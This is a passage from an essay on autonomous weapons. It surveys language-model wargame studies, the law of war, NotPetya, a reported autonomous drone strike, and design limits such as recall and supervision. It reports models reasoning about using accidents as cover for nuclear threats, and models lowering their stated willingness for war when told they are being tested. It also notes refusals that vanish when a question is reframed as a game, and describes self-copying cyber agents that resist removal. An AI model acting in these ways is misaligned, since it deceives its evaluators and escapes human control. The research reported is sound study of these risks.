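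Later experiments mostly used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because armed forces had begun testing them as advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination 10 times.

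None of the models significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. These were only 0.21% of its actions, because the countries took hundreds of actions in each game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it showed how much models could differ.

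Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

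Payne also built accidents into the game. Each turn, the game had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive action and telling only that model. The opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reasoned that one might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

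Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had already ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident removed the limit that GPT-5.2 was relying on.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17% of its games without one. Payne cautions that the scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in tests without time pressure may behave differently in an emergency.

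### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

Simple changes can reduce escalation considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

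These results show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed, but they are weaker evidence that a model instructed to de-escalate is safe. The model took no nuclear actions in the 10 games with that instruction, but by the same reasoning as for 10 clean weapon tests, it might still take nuclear action in up to 26% of such games. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

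League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the objectives in a game may matter more than the model. They had AI players act as two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

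If they are right, this is only partly reassuring. An armed force will nearly always give its AI system an objective, and "stop the invasion" is closer to Red's instruction than to no instruction at all. But commanders would have some influence over the danger, because they could reword the objective or say what the system must not do to achieve it.

Presenting the decision as a game may also affect what models choose. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. High rates of nuclear use in games may therefore overstate how often a model would recommend it to a real government. But a refusal that disappears when someone rewords the question is a poor safeguard.

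More games would not solve all these problems. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing meat a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong result. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to what has happened in the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. Researchers also can't check the results against a real nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, because there has never been one.

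The experiments with language models are also a poor test of flash war. The models took turns and made the kind of decisions that presidents and generals make, while a flash war would be between weapons that react within seconds. The experiments are therefore better evidence about AI advisers than about drones or missile defences. RAND's wargame is closer to a flash war, but its players were people trying to imagine how such weapons would affect a conflict.

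### Weapons that wait

Automatic systems can also make escalation less likely. A programmer can program a drone not to return fire, to retreat when it detects a missile, or to answer an attack only after a person agrees. The drone will not break these rules to save itself, as a frightened crew might. Stopping devices can also help by limiting how long a mistaken attack lasts.

The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, shows that a fast defence can also be cautious. It automatically creates a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and a person confirms every target. Shooting down a shell kills no one on the enemy's side, so the enemy has less reason to retaliate. An automatic defence that only destroys incoming weapons is therefore much less likely to start a flash war than one that also attacks whoever launched them.

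A state may not need its enemy's agreement to benefit from such rules. Breaking Defense reported that the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a wargame on how American uncrewed ships and aircraft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. In the earlier example with replies 1.5 times as strong as the attacks, one side could end the exchange by itself if it answered with half as many attacks as it suffered. The attacks would then shrink by a quarter over each pair of replies, even if the enemy kept replying 1.5 times as strongly.

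A drone that waits instead of shooting back may be destroyed, and an enemy that knows the drone's rule can exploit it. It is also hard to program a weapon to recognise when the other side is backing down. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, so a weapon that holds its fire at the start of a crisis may still fail to stop shooting later, when the enemy wants to end the crisis.

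Losing machines instead of crews may also reduce the pressure to retaliate. A government that has lost a drone has no deaths to avenge and can more easily treat the attack as an accident. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A lower risk of retaliation could also lead an enemy to shoot down drones more often, and each incident is another chance for an automatic system to overreact. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may be better at deterring attacks.

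## Harm to people outside the fight

A failing autonomous weapon can kill people who take no part in the war, such as residents of a city near the front or the crew of a neutral ship. The law of war protects them mainly by requiring commanders to foresee what an attack will do. That duty is harder, and sometimes impossible, to carry out with a weapon that nobody can fully predict.

### Three tests for every attack

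Under the rules that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises, an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, keep harm to civilians in proportion to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A state must also review each new weapon for legality before using it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these first three rules most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic rules as binding.

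*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. A gunner applies this rule when firing, while the operators of an autonomous weapon apply it in advance, by choosing an area and a type of target. The number of wrongful attacks then depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a drone swarm recognises every missile launcher but also mistakes one bus in 100 for a launcher. In a desert with five launchers and no buses, it would attack only the launchers. Near a city with five launchers and 500 buses, it would also attack about five buses.

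*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates, so the commander needs some estimate of the harm. Suppose a hidden flaw would kill 400 people if it appeared. After 1,000 realistic tests without a failure, a failure rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible, so the flaw adds at most about 1.2 expected deaths to each attack. A commander can weigh that against the advantage of destroying a missile launcher. After only 10 tests without a failure, a rate of up to 26% is plausible, and the flaw could add anywhere from 0 to 104 expected deaths, a range too wide to help the commander much.

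The commander therefore needs a believable upper limit on the harm, but doesn't need to know exactly what the weapon will do. A drone with one small warhead may be hard to predict and still have a low limit. If nobody can say how far a weapon will spread or how many people it could reach, the commander has no figure to compare with the military advantage, however large.

A commander might reply that the law judges what a reasonable person expected at the time, and that nobody expected the weapon to fail. This defence is fair if the weapon has a long record of working well, but weak if the commander had no basis for predicting how it would behave, especially if more testing would have provided one.

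*Precautions* include checking the target, choosing the means that would harm civilians least, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An operator can't call off a drone that has no radio link. The same is true of an artillery shell, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two. A Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, and an empty road may fill with traffic in that time. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a state could argue that jamming made recall impossible. But if the state chose to build the weapon without a link, it helped create that problem.

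Unpredictability also makes it harder to punish anyone for the harm. Criminal law can't deter a machine, because a machine has no criminal intent. *Warfare* (2026) suggests that it may be better to blame the person who decided to use the weapon. That works if the person could foresee the harm, but the less anyone understood the weapon, the more easily everyone involved can say they didn't foresee it.

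### Drifting mines

The 1977 protocol also bans attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, even if the target is military. Poisoning a river to kill soldiers at a riverside camp would be an example, because the poison would also reach the towns downstream.

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many drifted out of their control. China, which was not fighting, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people, many of them on fishing boats and small trading vessels.

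The conference adopted a convention on mines. It forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it misses.

The rule limits how long, and therefore how far, an unanchored mine can drift while it is dangerous. It doesn't require the mine to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat, which no mine of that time could do. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts about two nautical miles in an hour, but one that stays dangerous for a week could end up 336 nautical miles away. A commander can check for neutral ships within two miles, but not across the whole area a mine could reach in a week.

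The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A ferry can still hit a mine during that hour, and the rule depends on the disarming mechanism working. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Turkish navy had to destroy mines that had drifted across the Black Sea to the approaches to the Bosphorus. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. The convention also allows anchored mines to remain dangerous without supervision as long as they stay in place.

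### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the early 1980s the US Navy introduced a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking Soviet ships. It could fly about 250 nautical miles, far beyond the range of the launching ship's radar. The missile flew to the area where the crew expected the target to be, searched with its radar, and attacked a ship it found there. The crew could not redirect it or call it back.

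At 480 knots, the missile needed about 31 minutes to cover the full distance. By then, a warship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 16 nautical miles of its starting position, an area of about 770 square nautical miles. If the report of its position was already half an hour old at launch, the area was almost four times as large. In busy waters, it could easily contain merchant ships, and the missile's radar could not reliably tell a tanker from a cruiser.

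The Navy took this danger seriously. In the late 1970s, a project called Outlaw Shark collected reports on merchant ships as well as Soviet ones, so that crews would know what else was near the target. The missile also carried a receiver that helped it identify warships by their radar signals. Naval writers have since often cited the risk to neutral ships as a reason commanders were reluctant to rely on the missile at long range.

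It is harder to say how much this fear limited the missile's use, because the United States never fought a naval war with the Soviet Union and so had little opportunity to use it against ships. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, when the Soviet fleet was no longer a threat and the land-attack Tomahawk was in demand. The crews' doubts were probably one of several reasons for the withdrawal. Still, those doubts show that responsible officers may be unwilling to fire a weapon at its full range. If a state counts on such a weapon in an emergency, its commanders may hold back, or they may fire only because the emergency has lowered their standards.

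### NotPetya

NotPetya was a self-spreading cyberweapon that caused enormous damage to companies outside the conflict it was used in. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. On June 27, 2017, the attackers sent it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes. On each infected computer, NotPetya collected passwords from memory and tried them on other machines on the same network. It also used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It then scrambled the computer's data and displayed a ransom demand, although paying would not have recovered the data.

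NotPetya spread abroad without searching the whole internet for victims, because international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers and lost up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck reported losing about $870 million, and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million. NotPetya also disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* puts the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another worm from 2017, at more than $14 billion.

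It isn't clear that NotPetya's operators lost control of it, in the sense that it did something they didn't intend. NotPetya also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that it spread further than they wanted. But they may have expected it to spread and not cared. The losses to Maersk and Merck would be the same either way, and no one could have stopped it in time because it did most of its damage within hours.

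The law's tests are poorly suited to this kind of harm. Proportionality covers civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects. Lawyers disagree about whether scrambling data damages an object, and a two-week factory shutdown may not count. A commander could therefore meet the legal test while using a weapon that costs uninvolved companies billions.

### AI agents against power and water

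NotPetya contained no AI and followed simple rules. *Military AI Cyber Agents* argues that a version able to plan would be far more dangerous to civilians. Such an agent could read responses from the systems it attacked, adjust its methods and choose where to go next. According to the paper, states are likely to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because they can coerce other governments by threatening to disrupt civilian life. Smaller powers might also want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys or cuts off the government. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

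An agent on a single computer is easy to switch off. But if it has copied itself, or divided itself among machines in several countries, defenders have to find every copy or part, because any that remain can replace those removed. According to the paper, removing such an agent completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

When the paper appeared in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. The paper found that AI tools could already handle most stages of a cyberattack but were weakest at deciding for themselves what to do inside a network. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 suggest that this is now less of an obstacle, since the models worked for many hours in real organisations' systems without human direction.

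One objection is that software which often fails in unfamiliar conditions will stall or be detected. The paper responds that computer networks are easier to understand than battlefields, because data travel in standard formats that include labels. This is true, but it helps the agent move around more than it helps protect civilians, because the label on a message doesn't show whether a hospital depends on the machine that sent it.

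Another objection is that a large AI model could not copy itself unnoticed. The paper cites thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims failed to detect in time. But a copied model also needs suitable hardware to run on. NotPetya took up a few hundred kilobytes and ran on ordinary office computers, whereas an advanced model needs powerful chips. According to the paper, splitting a model among distant machines would make it slower and harder to coordinate, but engineers will probably overcome this within a few years. Until they do, a stray agent would most likely survive in poorly monitored data centres and attack pumping stations from a distance.

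An agent that can plan could also be more careful than NotPetya. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment around 2010, infected about 100,000 computers but damaged very few of them, because its makers wrote it to act only on one arrangement of industrial equipment. A more intelligent agent could make such checks better, but this would help bystanders only if the state that built it wanted to spare them, and a weapon for coercing civilians is meant to harm them.

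### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The Hindustan Times reports that they had been sheltering nearby.

Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others on the city, and told The New York Times they had concluded that the drone chose its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes their evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The module was not encrypted, so the specialists could examine the terrain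 images that kept the drone on course, and code that they said showed which objects the software had learned to attack.

The missing antenna proves little, because a drone can follow a programmed route without one. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports the counter-argument that a drone following a programmed route would not need an Nvidia chip. But this drone apparently navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images, which also takes a capable computer. The code is therefore by far the best evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it.

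Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the minicomputers were its product, but the photographs were of two other drones that had not exploded. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that if the findings are correct, the attack is the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

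Nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed the conclusion. Reuters said it could not verify the reports. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* says that UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment on them the day after the Times published its article, and that The Guardian had reported only one death. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Even so, the evidence is consistent, and autonomous targeting is the most likely explanation.

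Confirmation would still not show whether the drone chose the propane tanks and steered badly or mistook something else for a tank, and engineers would correct these faults in different ways. The investigators think the software "most likely" picked the propane tanks, but the drone transmitted nothing that could show what it had selected.

The most serious wrong may also have happened before the launch. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia's tests in the city were aimed at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, and it is not clear why. If Russian engineers trained a weapon to hunt for equipment at petrol stations that served only civilians, they failed the test of distinction, and a pilot with the same orders would have failed it too. Autonomy made more difference to precautions, because a pilot watching live video might have seen people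 sheltering and turned the drone away, and nobody could do that here. It is doubtful that a Russian pilot would have done so, given that Russian air attacks have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians.

Ukraine tests such weapons too. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that autonomous drones had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, but that claim also comes from only one side.

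### How language models choose targets

Armed forces are introducing language models into planning software that proposes targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models would treat civilians. In each of 90 simulations, six copies of one model each controlled an imaginary country in a 14-turn air war. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of those 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five on plainly civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

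| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that behaves acceptably at the start of a war may therefore cause much more harm later.

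The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them. But the list openly described these targets as a hospital or a refugee camp, so the models had not misidentified them, and better sensors would not have helped.

The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the actions on the list are strikes, which may encourage violence, and there were no human players for comparison. Each model played only 30 simulations, so the difference in civilian strikes is statistically reliable only between Gemini and Llama. All three models are now well out of date.

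*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, including cases with human shields and protected buildings. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models that could run on battlefield hardware broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Compressing models to fit on weaker hardware made their performance much worse, while prompting them to reason step by step reduced violations. This is a problem for a state that wants weapons to work through jamming, because a weapon without a link to a data centre has to run its software on the hardware it carries. The weapons that are hardest to supervise may therefore also have the least capable software.

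Good results on such tests may also be misleading. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model gave a lower number.

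Without that sentence, the chance of winning had the most influence on the decision for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the most influence for 12. This was mainly because success and public support had less influence, and there was no clear evidence that civilian casualties had more influence overall. The question was about starting a war, but the same problem could affect tests of targeting. A military testing how its planning software will treat civilians should avoid stating that purpose in the test.

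### Whether a state may shift the risk to others

A state that defends itself with an unpredictable weapon moves some of the danger from its own soldiers and citizens to other people. Some of these people, such as the residents of a besieged city, may still be better off because the weapon also protects them. Others, such as the crew of a neutral ship, bear the risk without gaining anything or having agreed to it.

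States have made this kind of exchange with ordinary weapons. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO put its pilots' safety ahead of a closer look at the targets by keeping most of its bombers above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Yugoslav air defences. No NATO airman died in combat, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing. Flying lower might not have saved most of those civilians, and a committee advising the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia found nothing inherently unlawful about flying that high.

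Those who would allow a state to shift the risk onto outsiders can cite total deaths. Suppose an invasion would kill 10,000 people, and an autonomous weapon would reduce that to 4,000 but kill an expected 100 people in a neutral country. Refusing to use the weapon would result in an expected 5,900 more deaths, and the people killed by the invasion would not have consented to it either. The aggressor also bears much of the blame for any harm, because without the attack the defender would not have needed the weapon.

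The risk to each bystander may be tiny. If a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 2,000 of the 2 million people across a border, the expected number of deaths is two, and each person's risk is one in a million. That is roughly the risk of dying on a 250-mile car journey, which people accept without much thought.

But drivers choose their journeys and benefit from them, whereas the people across the border do neither. Opponents of shifting the risk would add that a person attacked in the street may fight back but may not shoot through a passer-by to hit the attacker, because the attacker's guilt doesn't make the passer-by a fair target. The comparison is imperfect, since deaths from a wide failure would not be deliberate, but the state would still have knowingly endangered people for its own benefit.

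The state that decides whether the weapon is worth the risk also benefits from using it, so it will tend to exaggerate the gain. If a failure would harm outsiders rather than the state itself, the state also has less reason to pay for more tests or a better way to stop the weapon. A duty to compensate the victims would partly correct this, though a state fighting for survival may not expect to exist when payment is due.

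Philosophers disagree about how much more a state owes to its own people than to foreigners. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and general Amos Yadlin argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that a state should protect its soldiers ahead of civilians who are not under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009) that soldiers should take as much care around foreign civilians as they would around their own.

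Under the second view, one test is whether a government would release the weapon over its own cities. If it would not, it has no good reason to release it over someone else's. A desperate government might honestly say that it would, because its citizens would gain from the defence. When the weapon endangers a neutral country, a fairer test is whether the government would let another state expose the government's own citizens to the same risk to fight a war that did not concern them.

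The case for using the weapon is strongest when the invasion is brutal, the bystanders would also suffer if the aggressor won, and the possible harm to them has a known limit. Without such a limit, the argument from numbers fails for the same reason the proportionality test does. Nobody can say that a weapon saves 5,900 lives on balance without some idea of how many bystanders it might kill.

### Why the Red Cross wants unpredictable weapons banned

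The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants governments to ban those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, to ban those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The main reason for the first ban is that users who don't know what a weapon will attack, or when and where, can't apply the three tests to judge whether the attack will be lawful, and the weapon's effects are likely to be indiscriminate. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but investigators usually apply it after people have died, whereas a ban would apply before anyone used the weapon. The ICRC also has an ethical objection to targeting people, because it thinks a decision to kill someone should not rest on sensors and software. In August 2026 its president and the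 UN secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*.

Critics can reasonably object that ordinary weapons are inaccurate too. Antena 3 reports that some experts would like future weapons to be required to carry AI, because unguided bombs and shells cannot recognise what they are about to hit. But gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter and when they will land, so they can work out who is in danger. The operators of a drone that roams a city for an hour do not know where or when it will strike. The ICRC's argument is therefore persuasive for that drone, but much less so for one that searches a small, empty area for a few minutes. The ICRC does not specify precisely how much understanding is "sufficient" to separate the two.

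Neither the proposed ban nor existing law, which binds defenders and aggressors equally, makes an exception for a state in mortal danger. The one notable doubt comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court said that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. But the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided, on whether to leave open the legality of using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. A government facing invasion could try to use that uncertainty to justify using an uncontrollable weapon. The argument would be weak, because the court did not say that using nuclear weapons would be lawful in such a case, and neutral countries would have every reason to reject it.

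## Limits that keep an uncontrolled weapon from doing much damage

A weapon can go badly wrong and still do little harm if it is over empty ground, carries one small warhead or runs out of fuel after ten minutes. A state that can't make its weapon predictable can still set limits like these, though most of them also make the weapon less useful.

### What each limit cuts and what it costs

Some limits reduce the number of wrongful attacks, for example by limiting how many units share a flaw or how much ammunition each unit carries. Others reduce the number of people and objects that a failing weapon could hit.

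| Limit | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed area | People and objects within reach | Targets that move outside the area |
| Time limit with self-deactivation | How long a failure can last | Targets that appear later |
| Narrow target list | Kinds of object the weapon can attack by mistake | Disguised or unlisted targets |
| Few units or rounds | The largest possible number of attacks | The ability to meet a mass attack |
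| Varied software | The number of units that fail together | Money and extra testing |
| Human supervisor | Repeats of the first mistake | Speed, and trained people |
| Recall signal | The time until the weapon stops | Dependence on a link that an enemy can jam or imitate |

If buses and houses lie evenly across a region, a drone confined to a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres will come across about a hundredth as many as one confined to a radius of 20 kilometres, because the area is a hundredth as large. But this limit depends on the drone's navigation being accurate. If an enemy falsifies its satellite signals, the software may place it inside the permitted area when it is really over a town. Restricting fuel is a less precise limit, but false signals can't extend the drone's maximum range. A drone with fuel for 10 kilometres will not reach a city 30 kilometres away, whatever its software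 does.

Time limits have a longer history, including the Hague rule on drifting mines. A 1996 amendment to the UN's conventional weapons treaty requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A battery is a good backup because it runs down even if the rest of the mine has failed.

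Self-destruct mechanisms are often less reliable in war than in tests. Israel's M85 bomblet had one, and tests suggested that about 1% would be left unexploded. King, Dullum and Østern examined strike sites from the 2006 war in Lebanon for *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) and estimated that about 10% had been left unexploded.

Requiring more evidence before each attack can narrow a weapon's target list. Suppose a drone's camera mistakes one bus in 100 for a missile launcher, and a receiver that detects launchers' radio signals makes the same mistake with one bus in 50. If the sensors' errors are independent and the drone attacks only when both identify a launcher, it will attack one bus in 5,000. But if the camera recognises 90% of real launchers and the receiver 80%, the drone will attack only 72% of them, and an enemy can protect even those by switching off their radios.

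Limiting the number of drones reduces the advantage of a swarm, but sending them in waves partly avoids this problem. If a state launches 100 single-use drones in five waves of 20, and checks what each wave hit before launching the next, a shared flaw causes at most 20 wrongful attacks before anyone can react. However, the enemy gets time to recover between waves, and a missile attack that lasts one minute leaves no time for a second wave.

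Varied software makes it less likely that all the drones fail together, but it does not lower the average number of failures. In the earlier example, a shared flaw made all 1,000 drones fail in one launch out of 1,000. Suppose the state instead splits them into four groups of 250, each with different software and its own flaw that causes failure just as often. The chance that at least one group fails rises to about 0.4% per launch, but if the flaws are independent, the chance that all 1,000 drones fail together drops to one in a trillion.

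Writing several versions of a weapon's software separately probably won't make their failures independent. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same missile-defence program through a million tests each. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Image recognition programs trained on similar pictures are likely to share mistakes too. Each version also needs its own tests, so a state with a fixed budget would get less evidence about each one.

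### The recall problem

Autonomy is most useful when the enemy jams the radio link, but jamming also blocks any order to stop. Suppose an enemy cuts the link to 60 of 100 drones. Operators can recall only the other 40, which gained little from being able to choose their own targets because pilots could have steered them by hand.

A stop order may get through jamming that blocks video. Live video might need 5 million bits a second, while a stop order could be sent at 50. With the same transmitter power, each bit of the slower message gets 100,000 times as much energy, which makes it much harder to jam. Jamming is also patchy, so a drone may receive the order after flying a few hundred metres further. But without video, the operators may not know that something is wrong and so may have no reason to send the order.

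WannaCry, the self-spreading program that hit computers around the world in May 2017, had something like a recall signal, whether or not its makers meant it as one. On each new computer, it tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $10, which halted most of the damage. But some networks blocked the connection, and WannaCry kept scrambling data there. An end date avoids this problem because it needs no connection. Stuxnet's makers programmed it to stop spreading on June 24, 2012, though this worked only on computers whose clocks were right.

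### What a weapon does when its link fails

Designers have to decide before launch what a drone will do if jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If it continues searching and picks its own targets, jamming no longer protects the enemy's launchers. But the enemy could still jam the drone to cut off its supervisor, then lure it into attacking something its owner would never have approved. An enemy that wants to turn an ally against the drone's owner may value such an attack more than saving a launcher.

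A more cautious design finishes only the attack that a person has already ordered. The Department of Defense had a similar rule in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits that rule, but a drone built to start choosing its own targets when jammed would still normally need approval from senior officials, because it would have an autonomous mode.

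If the drone instead returns to base, the enemy can defeat an attack with a jammer, but the state keeps the drone and can try again. The enemy may also follow it home or redirect it. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the link so that the drone headed for its base, then falsified its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran. American officials doubted the story, but the method he described would endanger any drone that relies on satellites to return.

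Shutting down helps the enemy most, because one jammer could then bring down a whole group of drones. The falling drones may hit people, and the enemy can study any that survive, as Ukrainian specialists did with the unencrypted computer module from Zaporizhzhia. Shutting down may still be the right choice for a weapon that would otherwise attack a city.

It would make sense for operators to choose, for each mission, what a drone does if it loses contact. It could continue over a stretch of sea with no merchant ships, but return if it is near a town. When a drone has only seconds left to fly, finishing the ordered attack is usually reasonable, since little can change in that time. For an hour-long flight, the state should assume it can't recall the drone, and choose an area and a time limit that would be acceptable even if the drone never received another command.

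### How much a supervisor can supervise

Suppose each drone in a group finds a possible target every four minutes on average, and a supervisor needs 10 seconds to check one. One supervisor could in theory handle 24 drones, but possible targets turn up at random, so some have to wait while the supervisor checks others. The average wait is about 5 seconds with 12 drones and about 55 seconds with 22. With more than 24, the backlog keeps growing.

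A state that is short of supervisors should worry more about drones that fire unless a supervisor stops them (a human "on the loop") than about drones that need approval before they fire (a human "in the loop"). When supervisors are overloaded, drones that need approval make fewer attacks, while the others carry out attacks that nobody has checked. These unchecked attacks may go unnoticed, because an attack that the supervisor never looked at resembles one that the supervisor accepted.

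Giving a supervisor more time to decide helps only if the information is good. Early in the US war with Iran, American forces hit a girls' school that their data had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reports. Whether or not AI helped select the school, a supervisor who saw only that label could have thought about it for an hour and still approved the attack, though a recent photograph might have prevented it.

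### Human-machine teaming

Scharre prefers to split the job between people and machines. The machine searches, tracks and aims, while a person judges whether the attack makes sense in the circumstances and stops the machine if it does something strange. The C-RAM rocket defence already works this way.

Scharre calls such a team a "centaur", a term from a kind of chess in which a person and a computer play together. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. But the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning, and no one can give a weapon an equally complete account of what its side wants, or of everyone who might be standing near the target. In war, the person may therefore remain useful long after the machine has become better at recognising tanks. That is a reason to give the person independent information, because asking them only to agree with the machine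 invites automation bias.

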